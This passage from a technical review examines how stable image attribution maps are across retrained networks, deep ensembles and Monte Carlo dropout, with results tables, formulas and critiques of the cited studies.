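| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
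| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image and passes the differences back to the pixels. To save time, Woerl and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a tenth of the held-out images, and SmoothGrad and LIME on only 50.

Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and not everywhere. Its top-layer maps have few cells, so there is less fine detail on which the networks' maps can differ. The standard form of Grad-CAM also replaces negative scores with zero, which alone raises the ratio. Suppose the 30 maps were pure Gaussian noise around zero. With negative values kept, averaging would not cancel the noise completely, and the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18. With negative values set to zero, the average would be positive everywhere and the ratio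 would be about 0.7, although the networks agreed on nothing. The top-layer figures of 2.363 and 3.171 are far above that, so they do reflect agreement, but an intermediate-layer figure of 0.68 may not. Woerl and colleagues also found top-layer Grad-CAM maps of a dog photograph that differed enough to suggest inconsistent interpretations, though they picked those examples by hand.

SHAP did worst. Its noise was four times as large as its signal on CIFAR-10 with VGG19. Woerl and colleagues treat every explainer as a deterministic function, but LIME, SmoothGrad and the sampling versions of SHAP draw random numbers. Some of the noise measured for these methods may therefore come from their own sampling, which the experiment doesn't separate from training randomness.

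For the SmoothGrad row, Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients. On Imagenette, the extra smoothing did not raise the ratio for any of the three designs. Smoothing removes speckle from one network's map, but the important regions still differ from network to network, so a clean-looking map can depend on the seed as much as a speckled one.

No architecture was the most stable under every explainer. On CIFAR-10, ResNet101 had the lowest ratio for input gradients and the highest for SmoothGrad. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports a similar reversal in chest X-ray classifiers. It measures stability as the overlap between the areas highlighted in a network's maps before and after fine-tuning. Under LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 versus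 0.699). Under Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 was more stable (0.690 versus 0.643). This study compares two stages of one training run rather than separately trained networks, but it gives the same reason to name the explainer when calling an architecture "stable".

Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between prediction quality and SNR among the Imagenette pictures, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable map. They also checked their ranking of explainers on four pictures with a structural similarity index, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels. The ranking was much the same, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

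They suspected that their fast training schedule might have caused the noise, so they trained another 30 ResNet18 networks with ordinary gradient descent. The ratio for input gradients was 0.79, which they call similar to the original 0.59. It is still below 1 but a third higher than the original, so small differences between entries in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

To find out what makes some networks noisier than others, they turned to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They built simple networks with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, with and without ReLU units, and trained 20 copies of each. Three patterns emerged:

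- Wider networks had higher ratios, with a rise that looked proportional to the square root of the width. A plausible reason is that a wide network averages over many parallel paths.
- Deeper networks had lower ratios.
- Adding ReLU units or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, caused the biggest drop.

The cleanest maps came from networks simple enough for the training problem to be convex, so different runs could not end up in separate local minima. Even those maps had a little noise, probably because training stopped slightly short of the minimum. Nonlinear networks may give noisier maps because they settle in different minima or because they amplify tiny numerical differences, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing ReLU with a smooth alternative in VGG19 made no qualitative difference, so the sharp corner in ReLU is not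 the cause of the noise.

### What averaging changes

Averaging 30 input-gradient maps of ResNet18 on Imagenette raises the ratio from 0.589 to $0.589 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 3.2$ by the square-root rule, but the spread between single networks stays the same.

The same numbers predict how similar two maps should look. If $n$ is the number of networks behind each map, the cosine similarity between two independent maps (1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones) is roughly

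$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{\mathrm{SNR}^2 + 1/n}.$$

Agreement between attribution maps is about 0.26 for two single networks and about 0.91 for two separate averages of 30 networks. A second laboratory would therefore get nearly the same mean map if it trained and averaged 30 new networks, but not if it trained only one.

Woerl and colleagues state that averaging 30 or 50 networks pushes all the ratios in their table well above 1. This is too optimistic for SHAP, the weakest entry, with 30 networks. The average of 30 noisy maps still contains a thirtieth of a single map's noise variance, which the measured ratio includes as signal. Removing it lowers SHAP's ratio from 0.252 to about 0.17, so an average of 30 such maps would have a ratio of about 0.95 and be half noise. The correction hardly matters for the input gradient, whose ratio falls from 0.589 to 0.56.

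### Which random choices matter

Woerl and colleagues tested whether fixing the starting weights of ResNet18 makes maps more reproducible. The networks then differed only in the random choices made during training, chiefly which pictures were batched together. The SNR rose from 0.694 with varied starting weights to 0.830 with fixed ones, but the highlighted regions still differed between networks.

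The improvement overstates what the starting weights contribute. When all the copies begin from the same weights, any quirk those weights give the map appears in every copy and counts as signal. In a simple model where the two sources of variance add, the figures 0.694 and 0.830 imply that the starting weights cause about an eighth of the variance and the random choices during training cause the rest.

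Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness more thoroughly. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in the random dropout during training, or in all three. They used a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and fully connected networks for three tabular data sets. For each test case, they compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class and measured what share of their highest-scoring features matched. They scored the features with input gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records the change in output.

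On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement, and changing all three sources together caused about as much. On the images, the sources differed much less, which fits the modest gain that Woerl and colleagues got from fixing the starting weights. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar low-level features whatever the seed, and that images have so many pixels that some agreement arises by chance. But two random rankings share a tenth of their top tenth on average, whether there are 21 features or 3,072, so chance agreement can't explain a higher average overlap. As Apicella and colleagues acknowledge, they also used different kinds of network for the images and the tables, so their design can't identify the cause.

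With very little data, the features that gradient attributions select can depend almost entirely on the random seed. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, the features selected under different seeds overlapped no more than random selections would, with an index between 0.00 and 0.06. A t-test on the same data selected the same features every time.

When an explainer draws random numbers, some or all of the spread in its attributions may come from the explainer rather than the networks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran a control for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model to sampled coalitions. Their data had 30 features, all measurements of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its order of importance flipped in more than 10 percent of cases.

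| What changed | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The network (20 networks) | 380 of 435 (87%) | 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP's 50 background examples, one network | 47 of 435 (11%) | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP's 200 background examples, one network | 18 of 435 (4%) | 0.02 |

Caraker and colleagues conclude that differences between networks outweigh explainer sampling noise by about eight to one, measured as a ratio of counts above a threshold, not of variances. The figure comes from a small table, where Hwang and colleagues also found that the model was the larger source of disagreement. It shouldn't be applied to images, which have far more features for KernelSHAP to sample over. The control is easy to copy, though. Running the explainer 20 times on one member of the ensemble shows how much of the SD map would remain if all the networks were identical.

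### The frequentist reading of ensembles

Supporters of deep ensembles often give a Bayesian justification, in which the right weights are uncertain, the data narrow them to a probability distribution called the posterior, and the ensemble members are rough draws from it. Jain and Bates offer a frequentist account, in which the right weights are fixed and the uncertainty is how much the estimate would change with new data.

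Their target is the mutual information between a picture's label and the network's weights, which is how much less uncertain the label would become, on average, if someone revealed the right weights. They prove that for $n$ training examples it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for this picture and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of its estimate in large samples. They then prove that the bootstrap gives the same answer. If an analyst retrains on reweighted data many times and measures the networks' disagreement, the ratio of that disagreement to the Bayesian quantity tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

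The proof needs strong conditions:

- Some setting of the weights reproduces the true class probabilities exactly, and only one setting does.
- The probabilities vary smoothly with the weights.
- Training gets essentially all the way to the best fit.

Jain and Bates concede that the first condition looks doubtful for deep networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so the best weights are never unique.

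The theorem is about the bootstrap, and its link to ensembles is mostly empirical. Across the four data sets, the disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part of the bootstrap's disagreement, and the two ranked test examples in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. The seed part was also the larger part of the bootstrap's disagreement, so Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of a quantity that the theorem shows to be correct.

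If training always reached the single best setting, as the theorem requires, the seed would make almost no difference and nearly all the disagreement would come from the data. The experiments found the opposite, so the theorem doesn't describe those networks. The measurements still show that a deep ensemble captures training randomness, but not that its spread accurately estimates epistemic uncertainty.

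The theorem also covers only predictions. The step that converts variance in the weights into variance in the predictions works for any smooth function of the weights, including a smooth attribution score. But the most basic attribution map, the input gradient, jumps in a ReLU network as units switch on and off, so the result doesn't carry over to it.

### Same label, different map

Networks that agree on every label can still have completely different gradients. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this by construction for two-class classifiers that assign labels by the sign of a score. The construction starts with any such classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and made of smooth pieces. In each region where the classifier gives a single label, adding a suitable constant to $g$ makes its sign match the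 label without changing its gradient. The result is a second classifier with the same labels as the original and the gradients of $g$, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the boundaries between regions.

This proves that such classifiers exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Black and colleagues therefore also trained 200 networks with different seeds on each of two image data sets and compared their input gradients using a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. As a baseline, they compared a single network's input gradients for two different images.

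The two data sets gave opposite results. For microscope images of colon tissue, different networks' maps of the same picture had a similarity of 0.82, against a baseline of 0.18 for one network's maps of different pictures. For Fashion-MNIST, the similarity between networks was only 0.25, against a baseline of 0.50, so two networks' maps of the same item were less alike than one network's maps of different items. Stability on one kind of image is therefore weak evidence of stability on another.

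Black and colleagues also kept the seed fixed but left out one training image. On Fashion-MNIST, the similarity between networks was 0.62, well short of 1. Removing one image can hardly change the information in the data, so training must amplify the change. This also complicates the bootstrap, because some of the difference between networks trained on two resamples comes from amplified randomness rather than from the data.

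Their remedy is the selective ensemble, which predicts a class only when its members clearly favour it. It compares the votes for the two leading classes with a two-sided binomial test, usually at the 5 percent level, and abstains if the difference is not significant. Five networks are too few at that level, because even a 5–0 vote has a $p$-value of 0.0625. Ten networks need a majority of at least 9 to 1 when only two classes receive votes. Ensembles of 20 networks with different seeds abstained on 3.6 percent of the Fashion-MNIST pictures and 1.9 percent of the colon pictures. Whenever two ensembles both made a prediction for a test picture, they agreed.

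Black and colleagues averaged the members' attribution maps for the majority class. The averaged maps from different ensembles agreed steadily more as the ensembles grew, and agreement on the main measures about doubled on average across the data sets. Abstaining improved agreement further only where the networks often disagreed about the label, as on a small credit data set. The statistical guarantee covers only the label. Twenty networks can all vote for "shirt" and still produce 20 different maps, so an ensemble needs a separate rule for withholding an explanation.

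### Many equally accurate networks

Calling the spread an "error bar" suggests that there is one right map and that each network misses it by some amount. The objection is that there may be no such map. Statisticians speak of the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, when many models fit the data equally well but explain it differently. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

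$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}.$$

If half of the golf-ball classifiers in an ensemble use the dimples and half use the grass, each attribution map can be correct for its own network. More data would not remove this disagreement if both cues predict the label equally well in real images. The spread across the maps would then be neither error nor epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

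The evidence on images gives the objection some support. If disagreement came from badly trained networks, it should shrink when only the best ones remain. Apicella and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the overlap between maps hardly changed on either image data set. But for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two near-best networks also predicted different classes. Woerl and colleagues, who looked through many maps in sequence, thought that the variation came partly from networks using different features of a class and partly from background noise.

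For questions about the data, the spread between networks is informative whether or not a single right map exists. It should be described as the range over networks that this training procedure produces, rather than as "error", which implies distance from a true value.

Caraker and colleagues give a formal version of this reply. Suppose that one good network ranks patch $j$ above patch $k$ and another ranks $k$ above $j$. A ranking that is correct for the first network is then wrong for the second. Their computer-checked proof shows that when such reversals exist, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete for all pairs of features. They propose averaging over models and reporting a tie where the order isn't settled. Reversals are most common when two features are strongly correlated and about equally important, as neighbouring patches in a photograph must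 often be.

Whether an order is settled depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two patches' mean scores and on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across networks. To put the patches in the right order about 95 percent of the time, an average needs roughly

$$K \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

networks. A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 networks, and a gap of a tenth requires 271. Computing $\sigma$ takes the individual maps, not just the SD map. A tie from a five-network ensemble may also mean only that five networks were too few.

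Means and standard deviations can hide a split between networks. If half the networks give the dimples a score of 1 and the grass 0, and the other half do the reverse, the mean map gives both regions 0.5, which matches none of the networks. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged map only with its standard deviation or the share of networks that rank each feature among their top scorers. For images, it also helps to show a few individual maps, because they make it easy to see two distinct groups that an SD map doesn't show.

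An ensemble of one architecture samples only a small part of the Rashomon set. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions of each of six pretrained architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. After they excluded two architectures that mainly tracked image quality, maps were typically stable between versions of one architecture but agreed only weakly across architectures, even among those that predicted the ratings about equally well. The ten versions of each architecture shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in a small added part, which limited how much their maps could differ. Ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint have the same limitation. The weak agreement across architectures is more important, because an ensemble of ten versions of any one architecture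 would have had narrow error bars around a map that the other architectures did not share.

Claims about a whole data set can be more stable than claims about one picture. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, looked for classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. They ranked the regions of each picture by attribution, took each region's median rank over the test set and correlated the resulting profiles between models. These correlations were stable across training seeds on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. Averaging over pictures cancels much of the variation that makes a single map unreliable, but it only works where a region shows roughly the same thing in every picture, as in aligned faces or scans, and not in photographs of golf balls, which can be anywhere in the frame.

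## Monte Carlo dropout: attributions from randomly thinned networks

A deep ensemble of 30 networks takes 30 training runs. Monte Carlo dropout gets all its members from a single run.

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in certain layers to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. Most current software also multiplies the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average signal the same. The network can't rely too heavily on any one unit, because that unit may be missing at the next step. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network $K$ times, each time with a new random mask that determines which units are off. The mean of the outputs is used as the prediction, and their variance as the measure of its uncertainty. According to *Survey of Dropout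 Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the advantage over ensembles and other Bayesian networks is that the training procedure doesn't have to change.

### The Bayesian argument

In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that this variance approximates Bayesian uncertainty about the weights. Nobody can compute the exact posterior $p(W\mid D)$ for the weights $W$ of a neural network given the data $D$. Variational inference instead picks the closest match from a simpler family of distributions $q(W)$, by maximising

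$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid W)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second penalises distance from the prior $p(W)$, which expresses what the analyst assumed about the weights before seeing the data.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family $q$ that turns this objective into ordinary dropout training. Under $q$, the weights leaving a unit are either all zero, with probability $p$, or close to their learned values. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes this as a two-component mixture. Drawing weights from $q$ is the same as drawing a dropout mask, and the training loss under one mask estimates the first term. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, approximates the second. Training this way is therefore approximate variational inference, and each mask at test time is a draw from $q$.

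The argument has conditions:

- The network must have been trained with dropout, in the same layers and at the same rate as at test time.
- Training must have included a suitable L2 penalty, as *Deep Bayesian segmentation for colon polyps* (2024) notes in its summary of the argument.
- Dropout must act on all the layers whose weights are uncertain, which is rarely true of image networks.
- The true posterior must look something like $q$. Every draw from $q$ is a thinned copy of one solution, so $q$ leaves out the quite different solutions that other training runs would have found.

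### One mask per map

To get error bars for an attribution map:

1. Switch on the dropout layers of the trained network and leave everything else in test mode.
2. Draw one mask and store it.
3. Run the picture through the thinned network and take the raw score for the chosen class.
4. Run the whole explainer on that same thinned network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $K$ maps, then compute the mean map and the SD map.

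Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Each map should explain a single thinned network, so the dropout mask has to stay fixed until the map is finished. For input gradients this happens automatically, because the software differentiates the stored forward pass. A separate implementation of LRP needs the stored mask, since otherwise it assigns relevance to units that were off when the network computed its score.

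Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at many points between the baseline and the picture, and dropout layers normally draw a new mask at every call. Even if 50 points go through the network in a single batch, each gets its own mask. In a linear network the gradient is the same all along the path, so a map computed with 50 different masks is an average of 50 independent draws, and its standard deviation is about seven times too small.

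For explainers that compare altered images, the same mistake makes the error bars too wide. Suppose the class score has a standard deviation of 1 across masks, and an occlusion test covers a region that has no effect on the network. The attribution is exactly zero if the scores before and after occlusion use the same mask, but if they use independent masks, dropout alone gives it a standard deviation of about 1.4. LIME and SHAP have the same problem, although they average out some of the noise.

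### From polyps to brain tumours

Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2020), in *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to networks that outline polyps in colonoscopy images. Physicians miss an estimated 8 to 37 percent of polyps, depending on size and type, so such a network could be useful if physicians can tell when to trust it. The main data set had 912 images from 36 patients, with 547 images used for training. They compared three segmentation networks and used the best, FCN-8, for the error bars. For each image they drew ten dropout masks at a rate of 0.5, computed a guided backpropagation map under each and took the standard deviation at every pixel.

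In one image from a second data set, the network outlined the polyp correctly, but the ordinary attribution map highlighted both the polyp and an area near the left edge. The ten maps were consistent at the polyp but varied near the edge. In another image, the network missed the polyp and labelled a large part of the colon instead, and no region came out as both important and certain. Both results are what one would hope for, but they are individual examples. Wickstrøm and colleagues plotted precision against uncertainty for the predictions but made no comparable check of the attributions. Also, if the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from only ten of them is typically off by about 24 percent.

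The Bayesian reading of these maps is also doubtful, because *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation* (2018), a preliminary study, trained without weight decay, the usual form of the L2 penalty. *Deep Bayesian segmentation for colon polyps* raises the broader objection that this kind of dropout sampling often gives inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

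Fischer and Schneider (2020), in *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty*, combined dropout with LRP and called the result Monte Carlo Relevance Propagation. Their version of LRP passes relevance from unit $j$ in one layer back to unit $i$ in the layer before it according to the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the connecting weight, or zero if that weight is negative. A dropped unit has no activation and so receives no relevance, as long as the backward pass uses the same mask. They took VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, kept its training dropout rate of 0.5 and drew 100 masks per picture.

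On photographs of cats, dogs, birds and spiders, the mean relevance was highest on the head or face. The standard deviation was high on legs, bodies and plumage, and Fischer and Schneider connect this to related animals sharing these features. The standard deviation was also more likely than the mean to be high outside the animal, especially at strong edges. They show these patterns in example images but did not measure whether the uncertain pixels matter less.

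Fischer and Schneider also combine the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel in two ways. The ratio $\mu/\sigma$, a per-pixel signal-to-noise ratio, picks out pixels that are reliably relevant. The product $\mu\sigma$, which they call confusion, is meant to pick out pixels that look important but are uncertain. The product is hard to interpret because very different pixels can have the same value. A pixel with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 has the same confusion, 0.16, as one with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4, although the ratio is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. They also normalize each map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing the maps, so a change in one extreme pixel rescales all the others and adds to their spread.

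*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) replaces the standard deviation with percentiles. Its "intersection" map shows the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores, so a pixel is positive there only if about 95 percent of the members score it positively. Its "union" map shows the 95th percentile, which is high if even a small share of the members score the pixel highly. A union map may therefore not resemble any single member's map. For example, if half the members rely on a golf ball's dimples and half on the grass, the union map shows both regions and the intersection map shows neither.

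They also prove that the mean map is the explanation of the average prediction when the attribution method is input gradients, Integrated Gradients or the simplest form of LRP. The proof doesn't cover the LRP rule that Fischer and Schneider used, because that rule depends nonlinearly on the weights.

To test attributions against a known answer, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographic backgrounds, so that only the digit's pixels should matter. They computed 100 LRP maps for each of 10,000 test images, using either 100 separately trained networks or 100 dropout masks, with dropout rates of 0.25 in the convolutional part and 0.5 in the classifier. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random digit pixel outranks a random background pixel (0.5 is chance), and the share of all positive relevance that falls on the digit.

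| Map | Ensemble: AUC | Ensemble: share on digit | Dropout: AUC | Dropout: share on digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, dropout off | – | – | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map covers more of the digit, and that what remains in the intersection map almost certainly lies on the digit. The second conclusion holds up well, but the AUC figures probably have a simpler explanation. Digit pixels rank far below background pixels at the 5th percentile, almost as consistently as they rank above them at the 95th, while the mean map is close to chance. This would be expected if the scores of digit pixels varied more in both directions. The union map's high AUC would then mostly show where the scores vary, rather than where they are reliably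 positive. The mean dropout map located the digit no better than the ordinary network with dropout off.

Bykov and colleagues also tried the method on tissue from lung cancer patients, using a VGG-16 that classified 87 percent of patches correctly. The AUC against cancer cells marked by experts was 0.65 for the ordinary map, 0.61 at the 5th percentile and 0.72 at the 95th. The standard deviation was about 0.17, so the average improvement is small by comparison. They suggest low percentiles for finding the most reliable evidence and high ones for screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumour.

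Bykov and colleagues' most convincing use of percentile maps is probably an audit. Earlier work had found that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, and the watermark was still prominent in the 5th-percentile map. So the watermark's relevance doesn't depend on a few particular units, which is useful to know about a deployed network even if the Bayesian argument fails. Bykov and colleagues state that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation to the posterior, and they don't claim to have found its true modes.

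Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, describe error bars for surgeons who view brain tumours through a laser microscope probe. They first presented the method at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2023. They describe it as the first to build risk estimation into pixel attribution, although Wickstrøm and colleagues and Fischer and Schneider had published such methods about three years earlier. Roddan's group trained two small networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 to distinguish three types of tumour. For each image they computed ten maps, then displayed the mean as an improved map and the coefficient of variation as the risk at each pixel.

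They judged the mean map by ADCC, a combined score out of 100. A map scores higher if it highlights little of the picture, if the class score stays high when only the highlighted parts remain, and if the map changes little when recomputed on those parts.

| Explainer | ResNet18: one map | ResNet18: mean of ten | MobileNetV2: one map | MobileNetV2: mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76.6 | 77.7 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
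| Grad-CAM++ | 76.2 | 78.2 | 37.8 | 59.5 |
| Score-CAM | 80.5 | 80.5 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Score-CAM hides parts of the image and records the change in the class score. Averaging over dropout masks made no difference to Score-CAM but helped the other two methods, and helped them a lot on MobileNetV2. The 15,000 frames have limited variety, since all 5,000 frames of one tumour type come from six patients.

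The evidence for the risk map is visual, since the ADCC score does not assess it. Areas of low risk coincide with areas of high attribution, but the coefficient of variation falls as the mean rises, so some of this match would appear even if the spread were the same everywhere. Roddan and colleagues call the spread uncalibrated variation and acknowledge that others have questioned its Bayesian interpretation.

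### How the dropout rate sets the width

A small network makes it clear what the dropout standard deviation measures. Take a linear network with one hidden layer of three units. The attribution for one input feature is the sum of what it contributes through each unit, say 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, which makes 0.8. Dropout multiplies each contribution $a_h$ by 0 with probability $p$ and by $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. This random factor has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. Since the units drop out independently, the variances add:

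$$\mathrm{SD}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_h a_h^2}.$$

The squares sum to $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54$. At $p = 0.5$ the eight possible masks are equally likely and give the scores −0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 1.6 and 2. The mean score is 0.8 at both $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, but the standard deviation is 0.37 at the lower rate and 0.73 at the higher one. Changing the dropout rate therefore doubles the error bar even though the weights stay fixed.

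The standard deviation also depends on the number of units. If the same 0.8 came in equal parts from 100 hidden units, it would be only 0.08 at $p = 0.5$. The error bar therefore measures how concentrated the score is in a few units. The training data enter the formula only through the weights.

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the same for every input feature, so changing the dropout rate $p$ widens or narrows all the error bars in this network together without changing their order. With a badly chosen rate, the error bars may still show correctly which of two pixels has the less certain score, but the ±0.4 in a score of 0.8 ± 0.4 would be wrong. In a deep network with different rates in different layers, changing the rates can also change the order.

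### More data, same spread

Epistemic uncertainty ought to shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband pointed out in a 2016 workshop paper that the dropout spread need not do so, and Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend that argument. They analyse a model that adds up $H$ weights, each subject to dropout, and has to learn the average of $n$ numbers. Under squared error, all the weights settle at the same value. The spread of the output relative to its mean is then

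$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(f)}{\mathbb{E}(f)} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,H}}.$$

The spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the model, and it grows in proportion to the output. It does not depend directly on the number of observations or their variability.

They checked this with 500 weights and 3,200 numbers whose average was 10. Comparing their measured spreads with the ordinary standard error of an average shows how far apart the two can be:

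| SD of the numbers | Standard error of their average | Dropout SD, $p = 0.2$ | Dropout SD, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Making the data ten times noisier multiplies the true uncertainty by ten but barely changes the dropout spread. A larger network trained on a noisy but constant function had a similar problem. When its last layer had a bias term (a constant added to the output), training fitted the function's value with the bias and set the weights to zero, so the spread vanished.

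In the three-unit network, doubling every contribution doubles both the score and its standard deviation. The maps of Fischer and Schneider, and probably those of Bykov and colleagues, show high uncertainty on the animal or the digit itself. This may be partly because the scores there are large.

Defenders of the method reply that this criticism applies only to a fixed dropout rate. In the variational objective, the data-fit term grows with the number of examples and the penalty doesn't, so a rate learned along with the weights can fall as data accumulate. In 2017, Gal and two colleagues published a way to learn the rate by gradient descent, and *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, lists per-layer learned rates among the standard extensions. The survey also warns that Monte Carlo dropout can make wrong predictions with too much confidence and that its estimates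 are less diverse than those of deep ensembles.

The dropout rate can also be found by search. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, searched over settings such as the dropout rate and layer size, and added an uncertainty term to the training loss. Together, these changes reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 7.2 to 3.4 percentage points on a toy problem with two rings of points. The new loss alone reduced it to 5.4, so the search accounts for about half of the improvement.

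This reply is weaker for attributions. The search can compare dropout rates by checking predictions against test labels, but there is no label for how much a pixel's score should vary. A rate that suits the predictions may be wrong for the maps. One could choose the rate that best reproduces an ensemble's SD map on a few pictures, but that requires training an ensemble.

Even after tuning, the error bars may not widen in the right places. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* on curves with one input, leaving a gap in the middle of the training data so that each method had to interpolate across the gap and extrapolate beyond the ends. With 15, 50 or 150 training points, they compared a small network at a dropout rate of 0.15 with two Bayesian benchmarks, a Gaussian process and a network whose weights they sampled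 from the posterior. The benchmarks' intervals were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends, while the dropout interval stayed about the same width throughout. In two dimensions, with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but showed no more uncertainty there than elsewhere.

Pooling dropout networks trained from different seeds produced intervals that did widen away from the data, because their predictions differed most where there was no data to constrain them. Without dropout, the pooled networks' intervals came even closer to the Bayesian shape, so the useful part of the uncertainty in these tests came from the ensemble.

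These are small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take more experiments. But the result is relevant to the reply about tuning, because raising a single dropout rate would widen the interval over the data as well as in the gap. If image networks behave the same way, an image unlike anything in the training set could have attribution error bars no wider than those of a familiar image.

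### DropConnect

DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units, so a unit loses a random selection of its outgoing connections rather than all of them at once. Monte Carlo DropConnect also does this at test time, and the procedure for computing attributions is the same as for Monte Carlo dropout, including the fixed mask.

If DropConnect acts on the weights between the input and the hidden layer of the three-unit network, the feature reaches the three units through three separate weights, so its score has the same standard deviation as under dropout, 0.73 at $p = 0.5$. If a second feature has the same three contributions, both scores depend on the same surviving units under dropout and vary together, so their sum has a standard deviation of 1.47. Under DropConnect, the two features' weights are masked independently, and the standard deviation of the sum is 1.04. The two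 methods would therefore produce identical SD maps here but different uncertainties for the region as a whole.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, compared the two methods on a table of wine measurements and on MNIST digits, and DropConnect did better on most of their eight metrics. They were judging the variance of the attributions as an uncertainty attribution, meaning a map of which pixels make the *prediction* uncertain. The same numbers can serve both purposes if each member's attributions add up to its output, because then

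$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j),$$

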